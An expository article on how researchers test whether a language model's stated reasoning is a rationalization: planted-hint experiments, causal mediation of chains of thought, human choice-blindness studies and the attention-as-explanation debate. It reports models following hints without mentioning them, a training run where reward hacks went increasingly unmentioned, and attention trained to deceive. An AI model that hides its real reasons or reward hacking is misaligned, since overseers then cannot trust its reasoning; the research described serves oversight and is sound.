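# What internal evidence can justify calling a model's explanation a rationalization?

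## What the accusation of rationalization claims

An AI language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, in a text that researchers call a chain of thought, or give reasons afterwards, when a user asks for them. Either explanation is a rationalization if it supports the answer with reasons that did not produce it and leaves out what did. Researchers who make this accusation often cite evidence from inside the model. They record or alter the numbers that the model computes while producing an answer, and compare what they find with what the model wrote.

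Suppose a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, is shown a picture of a banana recolored blue. A user asks what color the banana is, and the model answers "yellow." *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on 493 pictures of this kind. The color in the picture outscored the object's usual color in 58% to 96% of them, depending on the model, so the mistake is common in some models and rare in others. "Yellow" is a mistake only if the question is about the picture. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested both kinds of question by having models name either the color of the object "here" or the color it "usually" has.

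The other case involves only text. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava began multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favored a particular option, always one the model had not chosen without the sentence. Say the professor favors B. The model now answers B and argues for it without mentioning the professor.

### How a transformer produces an answer

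Both models are transformers, as nearly all current language models are. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. That list is the token's first hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation as a running sum, in which every layer adds two contributions to the hidden state it receives:

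new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

In the attention step, each token position gathers information from the hidden states at its own and earlier positions. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If "yellow" scores one point higher than "blue", it is about 2.7 times as probable; if it scores three points higher, it is about 20 times as probable. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A reader who sees "yellow" in the text can't tell whether "blue" was almost as probable or much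 less so.

Images enter the model in a similar way. Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* that a common kind of visual encoder cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and converts the pixel values of each patch into a vector. A connector then maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The model described in *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) receives the image vectors and text vectors in a single sequence. The banana's blue color therefore reaches the language model as numbers spread over many positions, and the word "blue" does not appear in the input.

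The model writes the explanation the same way it wrote the answer, one token at a time, and has no separate instrument for inspecting how the answer came about. Later tokens can draw on hidden states at earlier positions, but each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, so whatever the model computes in its last layer reaches the later text only through the token it picked. If a user pastes the question and the answer into a new conversation, the model computes everything again from the text.

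### Five claims in one accusation

Someone who charges a model with having seen the real reason and told a different story makes up to five claims at once:

1. The information was encoded: some decoder can recover it from the model's hidden states.
2. That information, or something else that the explanation leaves out, drove the answer.
3. The reasons in the explanation did not drive the answer.
4. The process that wrote the explanation had access to the real cause.
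5. The model represented its statement as false and made it in order to mislead.

Claim 1 is the easiest to establish but supports the accusation least. In the professor case it is nearly trivial, since the hint is in the prompt. In the banana case it even concerns the wrong information. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues could decode the picture's true color, blue, from hidden states when the model answered with the usual color, but the model failed to act on that information. If anything drove the answer "yellow," it was presumably an association between bananas and yellow from training, which researchers would have to look for separately.

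Most of the dispute lies between claims 2 and 3. Suppose the professor's opinion makes a model start its reasoning with option B, and the considerations it then writes down raise the probability of B further. In that case, both the hint and the argument mattered. Zaman and Srivastava stress this possibility and argue that omitting the hint makes a chain of thought incomplete but does not by itself prove it unfaithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that tests with planted hints can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

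Barez and colleagues also offer a way to think about claim 3. A step of the reasoning is irrelevant to the answer if one can replace it with its negation and still get the same answer. Their example is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model correctly finds the third side, 13 cm, and should add the three sides to get 30. Someone inserts into the prompt the false line that the sum is 32, and the model copies it as its last step without saying where it came from. The first five steps are correct but do not lead to 32, so the stated reasoning does not support the answer. An omission alone would not show this. Barez and colleagues also require the reasoning to be sound, but they concede that a model can reason badly. An accurate report of bad reasoning is not a rationalization, so none of the five claims concerns soundness.

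Claim 4 is ambiguous, because a process can have access to the hint without having access to the fact that the hint decided the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced models that write a separate thinking text before their visible answer. In 55.4% of these cases, the thinking text mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. The model therefore had access to the hint when it wrote its answer, but this doesn't show whether anything in the model represented the hint as the cause. Claim 5 also requires evidence of something like belief and intent.

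Different words for a bad explanation need different subsets of these claims.

| Word | Meaning | Claims it needs | Claims it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete explanation | It leaves out something that helped to drive the answer | 2 | none |
| Confabulation | It gives reasons that did not produce the answer, without access to the real cause and without any aim to mislead | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
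| Rationalization | It supports the answer with reasons that did not produce it and leaves out what did | 2 and 3 | none |
| Lie | A speaker who represents a statement as false makes it in order to mislead | 5 | none |

Every rationalization is an incomplete explanation, but most incomplete explanations are not rationalizations. All explanations omit something, and the omission matters only if the missing factor affected the answer. A model cannot use information it does not have, so claim 2 implies claim 1 whenever the hidden cause is a piece of information. The table therefore omits claim 1.

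Strictly speaking, a lie requires only claim 5. A student who wrongly believes that a professor's opinion swayed her, and denies it to look independent, is lying even though her denial is true. A rationalization doesn't require an intent to deceive. The popular version of the charge, that the model knew its real reason and gave a false one to hide it, requires all five claims.

The banana answer fits none of these descriptions yet, because it is a one-word wrong report with no reasons that could be idle or sincere. It becomes a candidate for rationalization only when the model adds an explanation. If the model writes that the peel in the picture is yellow, it cites something that cannot have produced the answer. If it writes that bananas are usually yellow, it may have given the true cause of its mistake. The professor case includes an explanation from the start, and the experimenters know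 one cause of the answer because they planted it. They do not yet know whether the argument for B also contributed to the answer.

### Reasons that people give

Psychologists ran into the same difficulties with human subjects. Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Such cues doubled the frequency of the target words (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers in other ways, such as by saying that Tide was the best-known brand.

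Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe such causes in themselves. People report the causes they judge plausible, and they are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. The students had access to the cue but apparently not to its role.

This evidence doesn't prove claim 3 for any particular person, though. If a cue raises the rate of answering "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway, and the brand's fame may have been their real reason. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that their subjects may often have been right that some other factor mattered more.

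A group at Lund University devised an experiment that can test an individual's explanation. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a continuation of the earlier research. In the experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people saw pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. In three of fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected face and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they had never made. Some cited a feature that only the face they were handed had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blond woman, which cannot have been the reason for their choice.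 The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

It is now in doubt whether people who gave such reports had failed to notice the swaps. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version with color photographs and measured participants' pupils. Participants reported 56% of the swaps. They later identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and their pupils had widened at these pictures too. Ten of the 41 participants never objected. Nine of those ten had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said that they had simply given reasons for the picture in front of them. The challenge is weaker for faces, which the original study used. In a second experiment with black-and-white portraits, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Johansson had told the British Psychological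 Society's research digest that interviews after the original study ruled out mere fear of speaking up. The two groups agree that people gave reasons for choices they had not made, but disagree about whether those people had noticed. They therefore also disagree about claims 4 and 5, which the wording of the reasons does not settle.

People may also come to believe their own rationalizations. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) argues that a person rationalizes by acting first, then inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopting them. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. For example, an infant pulls back from a ledge by instinct, with no belief about danger. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, the conclusion misdescribes why the infant moved, but it is true and will help the infant reason later. People can recover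 information held in instincts, habits and social norms in this way. A published reply, *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), objects that inventing reasons after the act is not the standard form of rationalization and that Cushman understates its costs. The objection about timing also applies to language models, because a chain of thought written before the answer can still be a rationalization if something else has already determined the answer.

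### Faithful and plausible explanations

Research on language models has its own terms for part of this accusation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, from a plausible one, which convinces people. Failures of faithfulness fall under claims 2 and 3, but the concept does not cover access or intent.

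An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words its output supposedly depends on. It actually highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. The danger lies in explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for example when a judge relies on a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so they would all fail a strict test. Jacovi and Goldberg ask instead how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

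Their most demanding rule is that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people can judge only whether it is convincing. Researchers do not always follow this rule. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought. The experts attributed about 42% of the unfaithful ones to "post-hoc reasoning," meaning steps that the model constructed to justify a predetermined answer, and nearly all the rest to steps with no real connection to the question or the answer. The experts agreed closely, but they were judging text, and Shen, Wang and colleagues note that nobody can observe the internal reasoning directly. The labels identify chains of thought that look like rationalizations, and could easily miss a rationalization that has no visible flaws.

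Measurements that don't use human readers haven't settled the question either. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they are still proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can change from one task or model to the next.

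## Planted hints: showing that a stated reason is incomplete

A decoder may recover a professor's opinion from a model's hidden states whether or not that opinion affected the answer. Researchers must therefore know the real cause from some other source before they can say that an explanation leaves it out.

To test whether a hint affects a model's answer, researchers ask the same question with and without one extra sentence that contains the hint. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, any reliable difference in the answers comes from that sentence. Researchers can establish this without looking inside the model, then use it as a reference point for internal measurements, for example when they train probes on hinted prompts.

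### Measuring the effect of a hint

The effect of a hint that points to option X is the change it makes in the probability of X:

hint effect = P(answer = X, given the hint) − P(answer = X, without the hint)

Suppose the professor favors B. A model that samples its tokens at random can answer differently each time, so researchers ask the question 100 times without the hint and 100 times with it. The model answers B 12 times without the hint and 46 times with it. The hint effect is 0.46 − 0.12 = 0.34, or 34 percentage points.

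Without the subtraction, a researcher would attribute all 46 answers to the professor's hint, although the model would probably have given about 12 of them anyway. If the hint never moves the model away from B, it accounts for about 34 of the 46, or 74%, but the researcher can't tell which 34. The same problem arose with the students who answered "Tide". This is why Shen and colleagues regard such tests as evidence about a population of explanations that can't settle whether a particular one is faithful.

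The count of explanations that don't mention the hint needs the same correction. Suppose 30 of the 46 explanations do not mention the professor. Up to 12 of those may belong to answers that did not depend on the professor, so the number of real omissions is between 18 and 30. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, report the lower bound, which is the rate at which the model follows the hint without mentioning it minus the rate at which it picks the same option without a hint.

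Researchers can also lower the baseline through their choice of questions. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints toward wrong answers on questions that the model otherwise answers correctly, so a switch to the hinted answer is unlikely to be an ordinary error. The questions are open-ended because a model can easily guess the hinted answer from a list of options but will seldom guess a particular wrong answer without one.

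### How often models mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In a version that Barez and colleagues describe, Turpin's group gave no verbal hint but arranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their chains of thought never mentioned it. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models argued for that answer in detail, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Position also influenced Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who didn't give it as a reason.

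Later models learned through reinforcement learning to write much longer reasoning before they answer. Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU (academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models probably did not omit it for lack of space.

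Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the option the hint favored. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly double the figure from Chen's group. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model's provider may have updated it, and that the judge applied a broader standard. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so there is no baseline rate of answer switching to subtract. Having the models generate text as predictably as possible reduces chance switches, but any extra sentence might still change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

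The choice of judge affects the result at least as much as the choice of model. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure accepted any text that matched a phrase such as "professor believes" and passed only the remaining texts to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase matching and panel |
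|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this option earlier | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favors this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took the answer from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor's hint, the same texts yield a rate of 53.9% or 97.3%. Much of the gap presumably comes from texts that mention the professor but do not present the opinion as a reason for the answer. The higher figure is relevant to whether the model disclosed the hint, and the lower to whether it disclosed the hint's role.

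Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models, including several from 2026, and subtracted a baseline. They gave each model 60 GPQA questions that it could answer and planted a wrong answer in a tag next to each question. Every model followed the hint without mentioning it more often than the baseline, by 3 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and by 38 in GPT-5.5. How often a model followed hints did not predict how often it failed to mention them. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but omitted them at only an average rate, while GPT-5.5 followed them moderately often and omitted them at the highest rate. When models had to do a calculation to find the hinted answer, the rate of following it without mentioning it fell close to the baseline in most models.

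### Hidden influences that nobody planted

Planted hints seldom occur in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden influences without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that reverse a comparison, so that one answer must be yes and the other no. One pair asks whether the Ajay River lies south of Salar de Arizaro, and whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs. In one of them, it reasoned that the river is in India, north of the equator, and the salt flat is in Argentina, south of it. That argument requires a yes to the second question, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

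Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful when the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers across all questions of that type leaned toward yes or no, and its errors followed that leaning. Among 15 models, the share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

In this design, the reversed question serves as the comparison, in place of a prompt without a hint. It reveals that the model applies no consistent standard, but the researchers have to infer what caused the answers to differ. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the form of a question biases the model toward yes or no and that the model then finds arguments to fit. They concede that the wording may instead change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may then produce the answer. In that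 case, the stated reasons did drive the answer, and claim 3, that they did not, would be false. A model with a perfect score could still be rationalizing, since consistent answers are necessary for faithful reasoning but don't guarantee it.

### Reasoning that carries the answer without naming the hint

The same doubt applies to planted hints. A professor's opinion that the answer is B might fix the model's answer at once, with the argument added afterward, or it might bias many steps of the reasoning toward B. In both cases, the model answers B and gives an argument that doesn't mention the professor.

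In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell them apart. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, a set of MMLU questions, asking each one 100 times with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint effect exceeded 10 percentage points. For each, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after the first sentence, placed that sentence under the question without the hint, and let the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

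A model that had never seen the hint gave the hinted answer more often as it was given longer fragments of the text. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. This suggests that the text influenced the answer, since the model should otherwise have ignored or corrected it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning." The hint biases a series of small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. In their full collection, for example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

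The written reasoning had some effect in these 40 explanations. The early part of the rise is better evidence of this, because a fragment from near the end may make the answer nearly explicit. Macar and colleagues removed the hint before they tested the fragments, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the hint's influence bypassed the text.

Zaman and Srivastava measured both routes by combining the question, with or without the hint, with two chains of thought. The model wrote one without the hint ("original reasoning") and the other with the hint but without mentioning it ("hinted reasoning").

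direct effect = P(X, given the hint and the original reasoning) − P(X, given no hint and the original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(X, given no hint and the hinted reasoning) − P(X, given no hint and the original reasoning)

Suppose B has a probability of 10% with the original reasoning and no hint. If adding only the hint raises this to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If swapping in only the reasoning the model wrote with the hint raises it from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points, and part of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning even though the text never names the professor.

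With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed from zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions that Zaman and Srivastava used in their main experiments. It was larger than the direct effect in some combinations of model and question set and smaller in others. When the hint was in data attached to the question, the direct effect generally dominated, which is more consistent with rationalization. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of that hint was negative, meaning that the reasoning produced with the hint lowered the probability of the hinted answer. A model can therefore leave the hint out of its explanation whether its reasoning supports the hinted answer or works against it.

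These results are the best support for Zaman and Srivastava's objection that hint tests overstate unfaithfulness. In their replication with the small models, at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers did not mention the hint. The usual scoring counts all of these as unfaithful, but Zaman and Srivastava regard many of them as compressed reports of a computation too spread out to fit into a few sentences.

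Their other argument for this view is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For the professor's hint, gemma-3-4b-it came close to 90% with sixteen attempts, although the other two small models stayed below 50%. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out for brevity. However, if each run independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, sixteen runs would also give about 90%, and someone who read only one explanation would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance alone does not explain why extra attempts barely helped the small models with other kinds of hint. That suggests the type of hint matters, but the explanations that omit the hint are still incomplete.

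Barez and colleagues answer the objection in one sentence about risk. The deeper disagreement is over their definition, which requires a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor. Under that definition, an argument for B that doesn't mention the professor is unfaithful even if every sentence in it helped produce the answer. For Zaman and Srivastava, the same argument may be faithful but incomplete. On both views a hidden cause affected the answer, but neither view establishes that the stated reasons had no effect. Barez and colleagues add that a high rate of mentions proves less than it seems to, because the other reasoning steps may still have had no effect and the model may have left out further causes.

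### How training changes what a model mentions

Training can also cause a low rate of mentions. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. To estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analyzed a small run that was not part of any released model. During the run, features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% rarer. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training directly on the reasoning caused the decline.

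Here the solutions provide evidence from outside the explanation, as the hint does in other cases, because they contain signs of the shortcut whether or not the reasoning mentions it. The reasoning mentions the shortcut less and less, but this isn't evidence that the model intended to hide anything. Training that discourages certain words makes text without them more likely, whatever else the model represents.

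Dhoot and colleagues saw a related change in OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. After it was trained to imitate sample answers, the model often worked out the correct answer, noticed that the hint conflicted with it, and openly followed the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it was more likely to argue for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight. This description rests on a reading of transcripts from one family of models, but it closely matches what people usually mean by rationalization.

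### Access to the cause

Even a transcript of that kind doesn't show whether the model has access to the hint's role in its answer. Suppose two models each answer B 12 times in 100 without the hint and 46 times in 100 with it, and write identical explanations. As they write, the first model's hidden states represent the professor's opinion as what decided the answer, while the second's represent only the considerations in favor of B. Both models have access to the hint, but only the first has access to its role. Counts of answers and mentions can't reveal that difference. To detect it, researchers have to examine the model while it writes the explanation, as they did in a 2026 experiment on reasons given after the answer.

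## Attention maps and heatmaps: where a model looked

Attention weights are the easiest of a model's internal numbers to turn into a picture. A researcher records how much weight the model gave each part of the input while it wrote a word, then colors the input to show where the model "looked." The weights measure how much the model gathered from each place, but not what it gathered. So if the model calls the blue banana yellow while most of its attention weight falls on the peel, the heatmap doesn't establish that the model saw the blue and reported something else.

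### How a model computes attention weights

The attention step of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. From the hidden state at each position, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It then updates position t as follows:

score(t, j) = (query at t · key at j) / √d

weight(t, j) = e^score(t, j) / (sum of e^score(t, i) over all positions i up to t)

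output at t = sum over all j up to t of weight(t, j) × value at j

The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is the number of entries in a key. The second line is the softmax function again, so a head's weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the input is relevant to what the head computes.

An attention map shows the second line, but the model passes on the third, in which each weight multiplies a vector that may be large or small. Suppose a head gathers information from three tokens of the sentence about the professor:

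| Token | Score | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "professor" | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
| "B" | 0 | 0.09 | 6 | 0.54 |

A map of the weights would highlight the full stop, which contributes least. The letter B has the smallest weight but contributes about eight times as much as the full stop. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, note that real models often put a lot of weight on commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages. They add that the pattern of weights can itself carry information to later layers, beyond what the highlighted words contain. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits Kobayashi and colleagues with one remedy for high weights on tokens that contribute little, which is to take the size of the vectors into account. Even then, a researcher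 knows only how much arrived from each position, and still has to find out what later layers did with it.

### What averages hide

BERT, a small transformer from 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every pair of positions has 144 attention weights. Researchers usually average them into a single map. If one head in a layer puts 80% of its weight on the blue peel and the other eleven put none there, the layer's average is below 7%, and the peel looks unimportant even if that one head supplies all the model's information about its color. Averaging also hides differences in where heads attend. According to *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026), vision-language models name absent objects more often when their heads attend to different parts of the image.

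Averaging over layers can hide even more. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared attention with boxes people had drawn around the part of an image that contains the answer. They measured how often a random patch inside the box gets more attention than a random patch outside it, so 50% means no relation. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, attention averaged over all layers scored 57%. The second half of the layers scored 68%, and a selected tenth of them, after some smoothing, scored 79%. Someone who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the model hardly attends to the evidence.

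The labels on the map can also be misleading. Earlier layers may have copied the professor's opinion to the position of the full stop before a late layer gathers information from it. The map would still label that position "full stop," although its hidden state now also contains the opinion.

### The debate that began in 2019

Researchers first argued about these problems in much smaller networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running memory. A single attention step at the end combined the hidden states into one vector, which the network used to predict, for example, whether a movie review was positive. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain such a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a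 different prediction.

Jain and Wallace mainly compared attention with the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. They ranked the words of each text by gradient and by attention, then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For recurrent networks, the average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset. For networks that process each word separately before the attention step, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement is lower in recurrent networks because each hidden state mixes in information from other words.

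Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained networks and left everything else alone. In one negative review, the network had put much of its attention on the word "waste." They found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same prediction, a 1% chance that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed that prediction by a median of only 0.006. The exceptions included a network that detected diabetes in hospital records. Its decision depended on a few telling words, and moving the attention away from them did change the output.

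Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention weights by deleting them. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the network still put the document in the same category. They then compared this with deleting a randomly chosen weight. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the decision, although these networks typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest this may partly reflect redundancy in the text, since several sentences of a question about sports may each be enough to identify the topic. They therefore also deleted weights one after another until the decision changed. Starting with the largest weights took fewer deletions than a random order, but often more than an order based on gradients. They concluded that attention is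 a noisy predictor of importance.

Later in 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the experiments with altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, point out that a network learns its weights together with all its other parameters. Someone who replaces the weights by hand, separately for every text, produces combinations that no trained network may ever produce. They proposed four tests:

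1. Fix all weights at the same value and retrain the network. On two news datasets, it did about as well as before (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them, where 1 is a perfect score). If a task does not need attention, its weights can't explain much, and altering them proves nothing.
2. Train the network several times from different random starting points, to learn how much attention varies anyway. On the diabetes data, the weights for negative cases already varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable.
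3. Give the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes data, it scored 0.753 with them, 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights.
4. Train a whole second network to make the same predictions with attention that differs as much as possible. This worked, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. The second network's weights were also much worse guides for the simpler network on three of four datasets.

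Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation." Two sets of attention weights can lead to the same prediction, so finding a second set doesn't show that the network didn't use the first. This is a good reply to the shuffling experiment, but a weaker one to someone who wants to know whether a particular word caused a particular answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their fourth test should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation.

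Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, met the objection about untrained combinations by altering the training itself. They penalized networks for putting weight on certain forbidden words:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total weight on the forbidden words)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one task, a network had to identify the gender of the person in a biography, and the correct label depended only on the pronouns. The simplest network put 99.2% of its attention weight on the pronouns and got every answer right. After training with the penalty, it put only 0.8% there but was still right 99.2% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a network that wasn't given the pronouns. Words in this network can't exchange information before the attention step, so the pronouns must have driven the answers through the remaining 0.8%. Pruthi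 and colleagues found that networks without such an exchange tend to enlarge the vectors of the forbidden words, as in the three-token example. In another task, the method led people to believe that a biased network didn't use gender. The trainers caused this deception, and it doesn't show that the network represented anything as false.

Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned the purpose of the debate. Someone who wants to know which inputs mattered can use methods designed to measure that, such as gradients. Gradients reflect the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one intermediate step.

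*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both camps argued mainly from experiments. We can't assume their numbers hold for today's models, but several of the arguments still apply. Vector size matters in transformers as it does in recurrent networks, because both multiply attention weights by vectors. The mixing that Jain and Wallace suspected gets worse over dozens of layers. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is also stronger for transformers, since changing the weights in one layer changes the hidden states from which every later layer computes its own attention weights.

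Attention is better evidence in a transformer than in a recurrent network, because a transformer can move information between words only through attention, while a recurrent network can also use its memory. If a researcher blocks attention to the professor's sentence in every head and layer, the sentence can't affect the answer, so any change in the answer measures the sentence's effect. This experiment gives much stronger evidence than a map of the attention weights observed without intervention.

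### Attention to the evidence behind a wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing* makes the modern case for using attention to infer what a model perceived. Liu and colleagues used questions about text in images, such as receipts, documents and street scenes, where people had marked the region containing the answer. They compared the attention each layer gave to patches inside and outside that region. Early layers attended mostly to the words of the question. Deeper layers gave the marked region clearly more attention than the rest of the image, even when the models answered wrongly. The pattern appeared in several model families. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it.

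The measurements support only the narrower claim that the models gathered more from the right region than from other regions. Suppose a model has to find the total on a receipt. It may attend to the bottom line because totals usually appear there. The vectors it gathers might encode the exact amount, or only that there is a price at that spot. The attention map would be the same in both cases, but only in the first could we say that the model had the right answer and gave another. The comparison also averages over many wrong answers, and in some of them the model may have attended elsewhere.

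For their second piece of evidence, Liu and colleagues selected the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions in 100 sample questions. For each new image, they averaged the attention of these layers, smoothed the result and darkened the parts of the image that had received little attention. Then they asked the question again with the altered image. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer rose in all eight models, by up to 11.1 percentage points.

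The improvement shows that the original attention was a useful pointer to the right region. It doesn't show what the hidden states contained during the run that produced the wrong answer, so it doesn't prove that the model had perceived the evidence the first time and failed to use it. The second run starts from an easier image. A person who fails to find a phone number on a crowded poster may read it at once when someone covers the rest, but that wouldn't mean they had already read it.

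Extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 required too much memory, so Liu and colleagues highlighted the images for these models using the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The largest gain, from 38.5% to 49.6% in the smaller LLaVA-NeXT model, therefore came from a different model's attention and can't show what LLaVA-NeXT had perceived. The four Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own attention, gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

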